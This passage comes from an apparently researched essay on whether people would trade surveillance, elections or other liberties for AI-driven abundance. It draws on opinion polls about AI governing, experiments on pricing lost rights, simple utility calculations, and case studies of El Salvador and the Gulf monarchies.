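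Ignorance probably matters more when the consequences are new. Shoppers can roughly imagine what a store will do with a list of their purchases, but few people can foresee what an AI system might infer from years of their messages and movements, or what a later government might do with the results. In YouGov's survey, between a quarter and a third of respondents weren't sure whether the government was already monitoring each kind of information.

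Each explanation predicts a different response to an offer of abundance in return for monitoring. Indifferent people would accept and stay content. Resigned people would also accept, but might withdraw their consent if they came to believe that refusal could work. People who had misjudged the consequences would want more in return once they understood them, but by then it could be too late to ask. An experiment could separate the three explanations by telling some participants what an AI system had inferred from their data and offering others an effective way to delete their data. It would then ask everyone to name a price.

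A quarter of the Americans in YouGov's survey had already decided at least once not to post something or send a message because they worried that the government might be monitoring it.

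## Would people let an AI govern, and what do they want from AI wealth?

An AI that governed would replace the human officials who remain in charge of policy under surveillance. Poll estimates of how many people would accept this vary widely. In late 2025, 41 percent of young American voters supported giving an advanced AI control over most public policy. In an international consultation in 2026, only 3.7 percent of participants wanted an AI to make their community's decisions for them. Most of the gap comes from differences in the questions, especially in the alternatives they offered.

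### Two polls on rule by AI

The polling company Rasmussen Reports ran the American survey for the Heartland Institute, a free-market think tank. According to Rasmussen's *Toplines* (2025), respondents first read that many Americans were unhappy with the effectiveness of their officials, agencies and politicians. Rasmussen then asked whether, "if AI continues to improve", they would support taking power from most human lawmakers and letting an advanced AI control most policy decisions. Forty-one percent supported this, 49 percent opposed it and 10 percent were unsure. Thirty-six percent supported letting an AI determine people's rights, including those to speech, religious practice and property, and 56 percent opposed it.

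The Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that wants the public to have more influence over AI, ran the international consultation as its ninth Global Dialogue. Half of the participants wanted an AI to help them understand community issues while they made the decisions themselves. When asked to assume that AI makes more accurate decisions than humans, 65.8 percent still said it should never decide the rules everyone lives under. Yet 36.6 percent agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their elected representatives.

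| | Rasmussen Reports for the Heartland Institute | Ninth Global Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 1,496 likely US voters aged 18 to 39 | 1,103 internet users in 69 countries |
| Date | 31 October to 2 November 2025 | 2026 |
| Decisions at stake | Most public policy | Community decisions |
| Options | Support or oppose AI control | Several, including an AI that decides, a human who decides, and an AI that helps people decide |
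| Wanted an AI to decide | 41% | 3.7% |
| Wanted AI help but not AI control | Not an option | 49.7% |

Rasmussen's respondents could keep the politicians whom the question had just criticised or replace them with an AI. They could not choose an AI that advises lawmakers or more influence for themselves. Participants in the Global Dialogue could choose either, and few of them wanted anyone else to decide for them. Only 8.4 percent chose a human who would decide on their behalf. About 130 people preferred to hand over the decision to a human or an AI, and about 40 of them, or 31 percent, chose the AI. That is much closer to Rasmussen's 41 percent, although the group is too small for a precise comparison.

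The answers about fundamental rules are closer still. Since 65.8 percent said AI should never decide them, about a third did not rule it out, which is close to the 36 percent of young Americans who would let an AI determine their rights. The two groups are not equivalent, though, because someone who doesn't rule out AI control may still oppose a particular proposal.

The 3.7 percent figure probably understates how many people would accept AI control of national policy. People can imagine deciding for themselves whether their town should build a library, but few expect to write a national budget. In national politics, the realistic alternative to an AI is usually a politician.

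People can also believe that an AI would decide well without wanting it to decide. At least nine in ten of those who thought an AI would do better than elected representatives did not choose the option in which the AI decides. They may trust their own judgement more than that of either the AI or the representatives, or think that a decision belongs to the people it affects. In every demographic group in the dialogue, at least 45 percent agreed that humans should decide because they bear the consequences and the AI does not.

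### How the wording and the samples affect the results

Rasmussen's introduction reminded respondents of politicians' failings, which probably raised support for AI. The University of Exeter's *Thinking about AI can make people more critical of human decision-makers* describes an experiment with more than 11,000 people in eight European countries. Respondents who first considered that human recruiters might discriminate worried less about discrimination by AI systems. Rasmussen's reminder may have had a similar effect, but the poll did not also give some respondents a neutral version, so we can't tell how much of the 41 percent comes from the introduction.

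Careless answers may also have raised the figure. In a 2022 Pew Research Center survey of an online panel that anyone could join, about 12 percent of adults under 30 said they had a licence to operate a nuclear submarine. People who answer "yes" to anything inflate support in a poll where "yes" means AI control, but they have less effect when respondents choose among several options. The Rasmussen survey used both telephone and online interviews. In that survey, 35 percent of respondents also supported giving an AI control of the world's largest militaries.

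Age can't explain the gap, because 67 percent of the Global Dialogue's participants were under 35. But neither sample represents the general public. Rasmussen surveyed only younger Americans who were likely to vote. The Collective Intelligence Project recruited the Global Dialogue's participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and they were mostly young, urban and used to digital technology. They averaged 16 per country, too few to show how countries differ, and those differences could be large. *Who lets AI take over?* (Yankouskaya, Almourad and colleagues, 2026) analysed the answers of 30,994 people in 35 countries about letting AI act as a companion, mental-health adviser, teacher or doctor. Willingness differed by nearly 30 percentage points between countries, even after the researchers adjusted for people's trust in online information and other attitudes.

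Both organisations had a message to promote. In Rasmussen Reports' *41% of Young Voters Would Give Artificial Intelligence Government Power* (2025), Donald Kendal of the Heartland Institute sees an emerging "AI strong man mentality" among young Americans and calls the trend dangerous. The Collective Intelligence Project, which promotes public participation, describes handing decisions to AI as "democratic surrender" and AI assistance as "democratic empowerment". The Washington Times (2025) cites commentators who put opposition to the Heartland proposals at six in ten or more, but Rasmussen found 49 percent opposed to the proposal on policy and 56 percent opposed to each of those on rights and the military.

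Older polls by IE University in Madrid show a similar dependence on wording. The World Economic Forum's *Would AI be better at governing than politicians?* (2019) reports that a quarter of 2,500 adults in seven European countries preferred AI to politicians for policy decisions. Interaksyon's *Could AI replace politicians?* (2026) reports that most Europeans in the university's 2021 poll wanted AI to replace at least some of their politicians. Support may have grown between the two polls, but replacing some politicians is also a much smaller step than letting AI make policy.

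People have had a few chances to vote for something like an AI politician. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) lists SAM in New Zealand, Alisa in Russia and Leader Lars in Denmark among the projects that got more attention from the media than from voters. These systems were far weaker than the AI of 2026, so we can infer little from their failure about how a capable system would do. The same paper cites a 2024 study in which more than 60 percent of respondents approved of giving AI a quarter of the weight in political decisions and politicians the rest.

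### Helping politicians or replacing them

Academic surveys that ask about both assistance and replacement also find more support for assistance. In *Democracy by algorithm?* (2025), Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara analysed answers from 990 Britons and 2,117 Japanese people surveyed in November 2024. Respondents rated their support, from 1 (no support at all) to 5 (complete support), for AI that helped members of parliament make better decisions and for "AI or robots taking decisions for politicians". British respondents averaged 2.12 for help and 1.40 for replacement, while Japanese respondents averaged 2.48 and 2.21 respectively.

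Nearly four in five Britons gave replacing politicians the lowest possible rating. The sample included adults of all ages, and older people were less supportive in both countries, so age probably explains some of the contrast with Rasmussen's young Americans. Like Rasmussen's question, this one mentioned the advancement of AI, but it didn't mention failing politicians, and the word "robots" may have put people off. British graduates were more favourable than other Britons to AI that helped politicians but less favourable to AI that replaced them.

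Engel (2026), in *Legitimacy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, describes a lab experiment that helps explain why people want a say. Participants, mostly students, earned money through a tedious task and paid 30 percent of it as a tax, which went to organisations on a list of ten. By default, chance determined the recipient, but participants could pay for a system in which their votes counted. The more influence they had, the more they paid for it and the more honestly they paid the tax. Most also believed, correctly, that they would find other participants' choices acceptable. Engel concludes that people wanted influence mainly so they could send the money where they wanted.

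If voters think about elections in the same way, an AI that reliably gave them the policies they wanted would weaken their reason to vote. But Engel's participants were deciding about small donations, and many in the Global Dialogue thought humans should decide because they bear the consequences. A national election also lets people remove a government whose aims have changed, an option the experiment did not include.

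In the British experiment in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, descriptions of efficient AI raised people's trust in government but lowered their sense of control. Both fell sharply when people were also told that the decisions were opaque, that they could not challenge them, or that the government could no longer do without the system. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, who ran the experiment, call this pattern "failure by success", because early benefits can hide a loss of control that people notice only later. A government that wanted support for AI rule would therefore have a reason to advertise the benefits and leave out how hard the change would be to reverse.

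Opinions on the subject are still easy to change. King's College London's *Study points to opportunity for governments to work with public* (2026) describes an experiment in which Yotam Margalit and Shir Raviv assigned more than 1,500 workers to a human or an algorithmic manager. Working for the algorithm affected their job satisfaction and performance but not their views on AI in public policy. Reading expert comments about AI's benefits or risks did change those views, and the change was still measurable days later, even among people who had started with the opposite opinion. Neither the 41 percent nor the 3.7 percent is therefore a good forecast of how people would vote after a long campaign.

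### Jobs before income

None of these questions about AI rule mentioned money. In its eighth Global Dialogue, the Collective Intelligence Project asked 1,041 people in 64 countries what they wanted from the wealth AI might create. Participants compared two societies in which AI did most tasks. One guaranteed everyone a job with shorter hours and better conditions, while the other guaranteed an income and was no longer centred on work. *People Want Jobs, Not UBI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that 52 percent preferred the guaranteed jobs, 39 percent preferred the guaranteed income, and 9 percent had no preference.

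The jobs option came with better working conditions, so the result probably overstates how much people value work as it is now. Only 26.6 percent said their current job met their own definition of a good one. Jobs still led in every region with enough participants to compare, though by a smaller margin in North America (47 to 41 percent). People who struggled financially also preferred jobs, but those among them who disliked their current job split about evenly. Those who chose jobs mostly wrote about purpose, identity and contact with other people.

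A much larger survey, by Blue Rose Research, had a similar result. It asked 12,000 Americans to imagine a world where robots and AI did almost all paid work. Ramamurti reports in *How Americans Feel About a World Without Paid Work* that they preferred a government guarantee of jobs to a basic income. Even among younger respondents and non-voters, fewer than 30 percent welcomed the chance to pursue their own interests instead of working.

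An offer of only a monthly payment would therefore leave out something many people want. A ruler could also guarantee jobs, but citizens who depended on the state for both work and income would have more to lose by opposing it.

Fear of losing work may also weaken people's attachment to democracy before anyone offers them abundance in exchange for control. *Perceiving AI as labor-replacing reduces democratic legitimacy* (2026) reports two experiments with about 1,200 people each, one in Britain and one in the United States. Participants who read that AI replaces jobs reported a greater loss of trust in democracy, and less willingness to take political action over AI's future, than those who read that it creates jobs. The effect of one short text may fade quickly, but many people already expect to lose work to AI. In the eighth Global Dialogue, 40 percent thought their own job was likely to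 be automated within ten years, and only 21 percent thought it should be.

### Public services or cash

People's views on how to share AI wealth seem contradictory. When asked what they would want for their community if AI automated many jobs, 57 percent of participants in the eighth dialogue chose free public services, such as health care, education and housing. Direct cash came last, at 10 percent. But when the project asked how a global AI fund should deliver its money, 67 percent wanted cash sent straight to people, and only 9 percent wanted government grants or better public services. If the same people answered both questions, at least 24 percent of them chose services for their community but cash from the fund.

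The Collective Intelligence Project suspects that people want public services but don't trust public institutions to provide them. Fifty-six percent of participants distrusted their government to do what is right, and 27 percent trusted it. Their most common worry about an AI fund was corruption (48.7 percent), followed by government interference (32.2 percent). Distrust is a likely explanation, but the questions also differed in other ways. People may want their own town to run hospitals but doubt that a distant global fund could. Comparing answers from people who do and don't trust their government would show how much distrust matters.

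Participants also thought the public had a claim to the wealth. Forty-six percent said people should share AI's benefits because AI is built on shared human knowledge, while 32 percent saw the money as compensation for lost jobs. In the Blue Rose survey, the most common answer to who should own robots and AI systems was every citizen, in equal shares. People who believe they already own part of the wealth may resent a government that demands their vote or their privacy in return for it. They might still accept the deal if they saw no other way to get the money.

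Even so, when the project asked participants how a global AI fund should choose its council members, 48 percent said mainly for their expertise, 34 percent preferred elections and 11 percent wanted governments to appoint them. A promise of expert management might make people more willing to accept an unelected body that distributes AI wealth, though this result doesn't show that they care little about electing their own government.

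### Distrust can push people both ways

People who distrust their government have good reason to refuse control in return for abundance. They may doubt that the money will arrive, and they could not vote the government out if it broke its promise. This fits with the preference for direct cash, and with the pandemic, when supporters of the governing party were more willing than others to give up rights.

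The same distrust can make an AI look like a better ruler. *Experts replacing governments?* (Vittori and Paulis, 2024) used World Values Survey data from 58 countries and found that people with little trust in politics were more favourable to experts replacing politicians. An AI that promised impartial and competent decisions could appeal to them for similar reasons. Kendal explains the Heartland poll this way, arguing that many young people think their institutions are too broken for AI to make things worse.

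An experiment with about 2,500 Americans shows that it matters which humans the AI would replace. In the summer of 2024, DiGiuseppe, Paula and Rommel (2025), in *Ad Machina*, asked whether AI should set the interest rate of the Federal Reserve, the American central bank. Donald Trump had first appointed its chair at the time, Jerome Powell, and Joe Biden had reappointed him, so the researchers could truthfully tell respondents that a president of their own party or of the other party had chosen him. People who learned that the other party's president had appointed him were more willing to let AI decide. Among those whose view of Powell changed when they learned this, support rose by more than 45 percent.

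Party loyalty does not explain the Heartland result, however. Republicans held the presidency and both houses of Congress in autumn 2025, yet 55 percent of conservatives supported AI control of most policy, compared with 28 percent of liberals. Kendal attributes the gap to conservatives' greater cynicism about institutions. In the survey by Pickering and colleagues, British respondents on the right also favoured AI decisions more than those on the left did, which suggests that attitudes to AI or to government in general can outweigh dislike of the people in office.

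In that survey, people who distrusted their government were not always more willing to let AI take decisions. Japanese respondents who trusted theirs were slightly more willing, and in Britain trust made no clear difference. One possible reason is the phrase "for politicians", which can mean either in their place or on their behalf. People who trust the government may trust it to use AI well, while people who distrust it may want an AI only if the government doesn't control it.

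Someone always builds and maintains an AI system, and people trust the makers much less than the product. CleanTechnica's *Study Suggests People Trust AI More That Government And Social Media* (2026) reports that 58 percent of participants in the Collective Intelligence Project's dialogues trusted AI chatbots more than their elected representatives. But in a YouGov survey of 51,993 Americans for Anthropic (2026), only 15 percent trusted AI companies to decide how AI is developed and used, compared with 20 percent for the federal government and 43 percent for independent experts. Anthropic had no obvious interest in a result this bad for its own industry. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a conjoint experiment in seven countries including China and India, found that people generally preferred public control of AI to self-regulation by companies.

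A company that offered to govern in its own name would therefore probably meet strong resistance, but it might win far more support by presenting its AI as a neutral adviser that gradually took over decisions. Researchers could test this by describing the same AI government to all respondents and telling only half of them which company built it and could change its instructions. If support were much lower in that half, the polls on AI rule would be measuring trust in an AI that people imagine has no owner.

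Distrust may also lead people to value their own political influence less. In the ninth Global Dialogue, 48.7 percent of respondents said one of the main things keeping them from having a say in community decisions was that their view would not change anything.

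## Would abundance make people more or less willing to give up liberty?

Everyone who answered these surveys was living on today's income, but AI could make people several times richer. Two theories make opposite predictions about how that would affect their attachment to liberty. In one, people care more about freedom once they feel secure, while in the other, they accept fewer rights if their rulers give them enough.

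### Two opposed predictions

The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel developed the security hypothesis from the idea that people attend to food, shelter and safety before they pursue other goals. Under this hypothesis, people who worry about survival want income and order, and they care more about speaking freely and having a say in government once they stop worrying. Inglehart thought people form these priorities mostly while growing up, so a society's values change as secure generations replace insecure ones. If this is right, citizens who had been rich and safe all their lives would be hard to win over with a promise of money.

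Desai, Olofsgård and Yousef (2009), in *The Logic of Authoritarian Bargains*, describe the opposite mechanism. In their model, a ruler controls a sum of money, such as oil revenue, and would like to keep all of it and decide policy alone. But citizens can revolt. If they win, they take the money and choose the policy. If they lose, they get no money and the policy the ruler prefers. The ruler therefore offers the cheapest mix of payments and political influence that keeps them from revolting. In simplified form, citizens accept the offer if:

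satisfaction with payments + satisfaction with policy ≥ p × (value of winning) + (1 − p) × (value of losing)

Here p is the chance that a revolt succeeds. A ruler who pays more can allow less influence, and the reverse.

When a ruler gets richer, a successful revolt becomes more rewarding, so the ruler has to offer citizens more money and more political rights. But a richer ruler also values each dollar less, and so becomes more willing to pay citizens instead of sharing power. Both effects raise payments, while political rights can rise or fall, so even this theory does not predict that wealth always reduces liberty.

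Desai and colleagues tested the model on 80 non-democratic countries between 1975 and 1999. Governments with more non-tax revenue, such as income from state-owned companies, spent more on welfare and allowed slightly fewer political rights. They estimated that a government with twice as much of this revenue spent about 16 percent more on welfare. But when they compared each country only with itself over time, the link with welfare spending shrank by more than half, and the link with political rights was no longer statistically significant. Part of the pattern may therefore reflect lasting differences between countries, such as whether they have oil.

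The data also record only what rulers supplied, not whether citizens agreed to it. In the model, people "accept" a bargain when a revolt isn't worth the risk, which is much weaker than preferring the arrangement. The closest evidence on attitudes is survey research by MacCulloch and Pezzini, which Desai and colleagues cite. It found that fewer people supported revolution when the economy grew faster or political freedom increased, and that freedom had the stronger effect.

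### Do secure people care more about freedom?

If the security hypothesis is correct, people in financial difficulty should put the economy further ahead of democracy than comfortable people do. The 32-country experiment found no sign of this, although about 60 percent of its respondents said they struggled on their household income. Those who did not struggle reacted more strongly to the invented countries' features in general, including both the economy and democracy. A comparison of countries with high and low scores on the Human Development Index, which combines life expectancy, schooling and national income, led to the same conclusion. In the pandemic surveys, disadvantaged people were even less willing than others to give up rights.

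Adserà and colleagues also found that elections affected respondents' choices about as much when the invented society gave them an above-average income as when it gave them a below-average one. This is only a weak test of Inglehart's theory, because reading about a high income for a minute is different from growing up with economic security.

Respondents' real incomes made a small difference. Within the same country, someone with twice another person's household income gave elections about 1 percentage point more weight, compared with an average effect of 21 points. If that trend continued, someone with ten times the income would give them about 4 points more. This fits the security hypothesis, but the effect is too small to change how a population behaved by much.

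People wanted more compensation for giving up elections when the income in the hypothetical society was higher. Respondents in most countries would have accepted an extra 20 to 50 percent of the national average income when that income was below average, and 50 to 100 percent when it was above average. The amount they required rose by a factor ranging from about two in the Philippines to four in Singapore.

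Elections mattered equally to both groups, so the difference comes from how much they valued money. Moving from the lowest incomes in the experiment to the middle ones raised the chance that respondents chose a society by about 40 percentage points, while moving from the middle to the highest raised it by only about 20. Higher incomes made people less willing to give up elections for money because additional money was worth less to them.

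### Why democracies last longer in rich countries

Adserà and colleagues think this helps explain why democracies break down less often in rich countries. A would-be autocrat has to pay rich citizens more. Rich citizens also have less reason to overturn an election they lose, because higher taxes matter less to people with plenty of money. *Why Democracies Survive*, part of a debate in the *Journal of Democracy*, uses evidence from 1920 to 2019 to argue that high economic development still sustains multiparty politics.

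Other researchers doubt that wealth gives this much protection. Boese's *How democracies prevail* found that more economically developed democracies were less likely to start sliding towards autocracy, but no more likely to survive once the slide had begun. Democracies were more resilient when strong courts constrained the executive, yet independent courts are among the safeguards that people would give up for modest sums.

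Inequality may matter more than average income. Rau and Stokes (2024), in *Income Inequality and the Erosion of Democracy in the Twenty-First Century*, found that few other factors predict democratic erosion as well as income inequality does. Rich countries with a long democratic history were also at risk if their incomes were very unequal, though national wealth might offer some protection. *Economic Inequality Threatens Democracy*, an American Federation of Teachers article, goes further and argues that inequality is the key structural predictor, rather than wealth, growth or a democracy's age. The United States is the obvious test case because it is rich and unequal, and Kaufman (2025) writes that its democracy is under severe pressure.

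AI could raise both average incomes and inequality. If democracies in rich countries survive because most citizens have little to gain from more money, widely shared AI wealth would make them safer. But if they survive because wealth is spread fairly evenly, a country where a few people own the machines could be very rich and still lose its democracy.

Wealth is also compatible with autocracy. Desai and colleagues found that richer non-democracies had somewhat fewer political rights than poorer ones, although this comparison leaves out rich countries that had already become democracies. An oil monarchy and a rich democracy can have similar average incomes but differ in who controls that income. Most people in a rich democracy are paid by private employers and keep their wages even if they oppose the government, while a state funded by oil revenue can withdraw a public job or subsidy from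 an opponent.

### What people would have after refusing

A small calculation makes the importance of this difference clearer. It is an illustration, and no study has tested it.

Suppose a person has today's average income, counted as 1, and doubling it would just make up for losing free elections, which is close to what the median American required in 2025. Suppose also that elections matter equally to this person at every income, as they did on average in the eight-country experiment. How much they would have to be offered to give up elections then depends on the income they would have if they refused, and on how quickly extra money loses its value to them.

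Satisfaction may follow the logarithm of income. Each doubling of income would then add the same amount of satisfaction, so it would always take one doubling to make up for giving up elections. Someone who would have an income of 3 after refusing would need an offer of 6 to accept.

Another possibility is that satisfaction equals minus one over income. It rises from −1 at an income of 1 to −0.5 at an income of 2, so losing elections lowers it by 0.5. At an income of 3, satisfaction is −1/3, and it can never rise above 0. Even unlimited wealth could then add at most 1/3, which is not enough to make up for losing elections.

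| Income after refusing | Smallest offer that works, logarithm | Smallest offer that works, minus one over income |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 1.5 | 3 | 6 |
| 3 | 6 | No offer works |

In both versions, someone who would have 1 if they refused accepts an offer of 10, while someone who would have 6 if they refused turns down the same offer.

In the second version, a ruler gains little by offering more. An offer of 10 persuades people who would otherwise have up to about 1.7, and raising the offer to 1,000 raises that limit only to just under 2. In the logarithmic version, a bigger offer always helps, but it has to be at least double what people would otherwise have.

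Suppose that AI makes everyone five times richer under any government, perhaps because many competing companies own it and their products are cheap. A ruler who wanted to abolish elections would have to offer people ten times today's income in the logarithmic version, and no offer would be enough in the other. But if a single government controls the same technology and pays only those who accept its rule, people who refuse stay at today's income, and an offer of twice that is enough. Abundance that depends on accepting a government's rule is therefore a much greater danger to liberty than abundance that people would have anyway.

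People who refuse could also end up poorer than they are today. If they lost their jobs to AI and had only half of today's average income, a ruler could persuade them without offering abundance, by restoring that average or, in the second version, only two-thirds of it.

### Does extra money keep its value?

The argument depends on how quickly extra money loses its value at incomes far above today's, and no experiment has offered people such incomes. *The AI Dilemma* (Jones, 2024) models how much extinction risk a society should accept in return for AI-driven growth, and its answer depends heavily on how satisfaction rises with income. If satisfaction rises with the logarithm of income, the gains could justify a one-in-three chance of human extinction. If it follows minus one over income, or any curve that flattens faster, the gains justify far less risk.

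The results from Adserà and colleagues fit the logarithm better over the range of incomes they tested. By a rough calculation from their list of incomes, compensation should have been two to three times higher in the above-average societies if satisfaction followed the logarithm, and about six times higher if it followed minus one over income. It was actually two to four times higher. But people's ratings levelled off above about twice the average income, which suggests a ceiling that the logarithm doesn't have. The ratings may also have levelled off because respondents were near the top of the ten-point scale or doubted that they would ever earn that much.

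Within countries, respondents with higher real incomes gave more weight to extra income than poorer respondents did. Someone with twice another person's household income gave one extra average income about 6 points more weight, but gave elections only 1 point more. By these figures, richer respondents would have required slightly less compensation for giving up elections, measured in average incomes. Adserà and colleagues offer two explanations. People who care a lot about money may be more likely to become rich, in which case AI wealth that reached everyone would not make people care more about money. Or living on a high income may teach people to want more, in which case abundance would protect liberty less than the calculation suggests.

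Comparisons between countries, however, suggest that abundance would make people less willing to give up liberty. An extra $1,000 a month, adjusted for local prices, raised the chance that Filipinos chose a society by about 15 percentage points, but by less than 5 for Americans and Singaporeans.

Money could also keep its value as people got richer because they compare themselves with others. Adserà and colleagues note that the value of an income should depend partly on what everyone else earns, which their experiment was not designed to measure. If people mainly wanted to be richer than their neighbours, making everyone ten times richer would do little to persuade them to give up liberty. But a ruler could still offer higher status to a favoured group, such as soldiers or officials, and this would appeal to them however rich the country became.

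The available evidence suggests that status is a weak motive for most people. In the experiment by Chu and colleagues, the prospect of being wealthier than most people did not persuade respondents to give up free elections. Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *What Do People Want?*, found that status ranked near the bottom of what Americans wanted more of. People may be embarrassed to admit that they want status. Correcting for this moved relative income up but left the overall ranking almost unchanged.

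### Health and longer life

A ruler with advanced AI might also offer cures for diseases and a longer life, which may not lose their value as people get richer. A rich person has at least as much reason as a poor one to want another ten healthy years. *At What Point Do We Decide AI's Risks Outweigh Its Promise?*, an article from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, reports that when Jones added medical progress to the models and assumed AI would halve mortality, the extinction risk worth accepting rose from 4 percent to 25 percent or more.

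In Jones's models, people risk their lives to gain more life, so both sides of the trade are measured in the same units. The models don't show that people would give up elections to live longer, because losing elections doesn't directly shorten anyone's life. That choice depends on how people compare health with political rights.

The study by Benjamin and colleagues comes closest to measuring that. Respondents rated many aspects of their lives from 0 to 100, such as their physical health or trust in the nation's courts. They then chose between small changes in two of them, such as four more points on one or five more on the other. The main analysis used 574,282 choices by 896 Americans on 126 aspects.

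The researchers calculated how much one extra point of each aspect was worth compared with a typical aspect. Family, health and financial security were worth far more than conditions in the nation as a whole, such as trust in the courts. One point of "your children's health" was worth 67 times as much as a point of the typical aspect. When a computer grouped similar aspects together, the financial security group averaged 2.7 times the typical value and the social trust group 0.21 times.

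Their data also test the security hypothesis, which predicts that richer Americans will care more about public institutions and less about their own finances. Income made no systematic difference to people's priorities, but people who rated their own health or financial security low tended to value improvements in it more. Someone who already felt financially secure would therefore gain less from a further promise of money, as in the illustration, but would still want better health if they were ill.

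The study is limited evidence of how people would bargain over liberty. Respondents traded changes of one to eight points. Losing free elections would be a far bigger change, and people who accept small losses may not accept a complete one. People could also trust the courts even if the courts were not independent. The respondents came from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks, and people with high incomes were underrepresented compared with the American population. Hebrew University's press release about the study, *Climbing Stairs or Supporting Democracy* (2025), poses but does not answer the question of whether being able to climb a flight of stairs is worth more than knowing that one's country upholds democratic norms.

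Even so, the huge value that parents placed on their children's health suggests that a cure for a sick child would be the hardest offer to refuse. A government that alone controlled the cure could ask for more in return than one that controlled only money, even from rich parents. If hospitals in other countries could provide the same treatment, rich parents could refuse and pay for it there.

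## Where people have lived under such a bargain, did they support it?

The experiments asked people only about invented societies. People in El Salvador, the Gulf monarchies and China have lived with fewer political rights under governments that gave them safety, money or growth. For each place, the questions are what people gave up, what they received, how researchers measured their support, and what happened when the benefit weakened. None of these governments offered wealth on the scale that AI might bring.

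### El Salvador: safety without due process

In late March 2022, gangs in El Salvador killed 87 people in three days. President Nayib Bukele's party, which controls the legislature, responded with a 30-day state of exception and has renewed it ever since. The decree suspended several constitutional rights, including the right to a defence and the limit on how long police can hold someone without a court hearing. *Latest poll results in El Salvador* (Muth, 2026) puts the number of arrests at more than 93,000, or about one for every 70 inhabitants. Human Rights Watch accuses the authorities of mass arbitrary detention, enforced disappearances and torture (*World Report 2026; El Salvador*, 2026).

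Salvadorans kept their elections but lost most of the checks around them. The constitution banned immediate re-election until the country's top constitutional judges allowed it in 2021. Bukele then won a second term in February 2024 with nearly 83 percent of the vote. Jacobin's *Salvadorans Have Traded Their Rights for Uncertain Security* (2024) reports numerous irregularities in that election. In July 2025 the legislature permitted indefinite re-election, abolished the run-off and lengthened the presidential term from five to six years. Bukele is running again in February 2027.

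Salvadorans gained safety. The homicide rate fell from 106 per 100,000 people in 2015 to 7.8 in 2022, according to a column in the American business weekly IBJ. The mass arrests can explain only the last part of this fall, though the column attributes the whole 92 percent fall to them, because the rate had already dropped to about 18 by 2021, the year before the state of exception. The official count also excludes people the police killed in confrontations. Still, in May 2026, 91 percent of Salvadorans felt very or somewhat safe from crime, and only 3.4 percent said they had been a victim of it that year.

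Bukele's approval was 94 percent in an October 2026 poll (Diario El Mundo, *Bukele aprobado por el 94 % de la población*, 2026) and 88 percent in a newspaper's poll in November. The most useful surveys come from Iudop, the opinion institute of the Central American University (UCA) in San Salvador, because its interviewers ask separately about the president, his policy and the underlying principle. For its latest survey, Iudop interviewed 1,271 people at home in May (Álvarez, 2026). The table combines those results with answers from a year earlier in Iudop's *Encuesta de evaluación del sexto año de gobierno de Nayib Bukele* (2025).

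| Answer | Share | Year |
|---|---|---|
| Crime has fallen under this government | 96.6% | 2026 |
| Bukele's performance is good or very good | 87.8% | 2026 |
| The state of exception should continue | 68.9% | 2026 |
| An authoritarian government can sometimes be better than a democratic one | 52.2% | 2025 |
| Society's well-being requires sacrificing some of the population's rights | 44.7% | 2025 |

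Support falls by half between the results at the top and the principle at the bottom, which 51.7 percent rejected. Álvarez Escobar (2025), in *Entre la Constitución y el aplauso*, describes them as people who disagree with suspending constitutional rights. That overstates the finding, because the statement was general and did not mention the state of exception. Someone can reject the principle and still think that gang members have forfeited their rights. In 2025 nearly four in ten Salvadorans wanted the state of exception replaced with other measures, yet about two-thirds of that group gave it a passing grade.

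Most supporters have not personally suffered for their safety. In a 2024 Iudop survey, 30 percent knew someone without gang links whom the police had arrested. More than 60 percent would not trust the police to protect an innocent relative, and 54 percent would not trust the courts to free one, according to El Salvador Now's *Population cites arbitrary arrests as a failure of the regime* (2024). Many people therefore know that the system could ruin an innocent person, but they judge their own risk of this to be small compared with the risk from gangs. More than half the population did not know what the suspended rights consisted of, according to Iudop's *El régimen y falta de información* (2024).

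Safety in El Salvador has not weakened yet, so we can't tell whether support would survive a return of crime. But the country's experience does show that safety alone can sustain support for a government despite economic discontent. In May 2026, 71 percent of people named an economic problem as the country's most serious one, and only 36.5 percent said their own family's finances had improved under Bukele. The share who wanted other measures fell to 28.6 percent in 2026, though people might be expected to want their rights back once they felt safe. Perhaps they think the gangs would return otherwise.

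AI already plays a small part in what the government offers. In late 2025 the government launched DoctorSV, a digital health service that uses AI to help with medical consultations. In the full tables of the May survey, UCA's *Resultados Generales* (2026), 65 percent said AI was improving care a lot or somewhat. The share who thought public health care had got better rose from 47 to 59.5 percent in a year. DoctorSV may have helped, but the government also renovated hospitals, and it controls much of what people hear about the health system. People can use DoctorSV without accepting the state of exception, although the government still gets credit for the service.

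### The Gulf monarchies: welfare without a vote

Citizens of Saudi Arabia, Qatar, the United Arab Emirates, Kuwait, Bahrain and Oman can't vote their rulers out, and their governments ban or refuse to recognise political parties. In return, oil and gas revenue has paid for public jobs, free health care and schooling, and cheap fuel and electricity, and has spared citizens income tax. This is the closest real case to conditional abundance from AI, because a small group controls a source of wealth that needs little of the citizens' labour.

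Rulers have tried to prevent unrest by spending money. During the Arab uprisings of 2011, Saudi Arabia announced about $130 billion in new spending, and the country stayed mostly quiet. Bahrain's king promised 1,000 dinars, or about $2,650, to every family, but this did not address the Shia majority's complaint that the Sunni minority ruled them. Mass protests began within days, and the monarchy put them down with the help of Saudi troops. Justin Gengler, a political scientist who surveyed Bahrainis in 2009, found that their economic situation explained little of their political attitudes, while whether they were Shia or Sunni explained much more.

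The price of oil fell from above $100 a barrel in mid-2014 to below $30 in early 2016, and every Gulf government cut subsidies or raised charges. Gengler, Bethany Shockley and Michael Ewers used a conjoint experiment in Qatar to find out which government savings citizens would tolerate. Qataris most opposed cuts to the subsidies and benefits that everyone receives, and richer citizens defended them as firmly as poorer ones. This counts against the hope that rich people would stop caring about money from the state. But the experiment only compared ways of saving money, so it doesn't show whether Qataris would have accepted cuts in return for more political influence.

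Reactions to the real cuts suggest that citizens mainly wanted the money back:

| Country | What the government cut or charged | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Saudi Arabia | Allowances for state employees, 2016 | The king restored them after seven months |
| Saudi Arabia | Value added tax of 5 percent and dearer petrol, January 2018 | The king ordered a monthly payment to state employees within days |
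| Kuwait | Higher petrol prices, September 2016 | Opposition candidates won nearly half of the seats in parliament that November |
| Oman | Value added tax of 5 percent, April 2021 | Protests over jobs in May, and a promise of up to 32,000 new posts |

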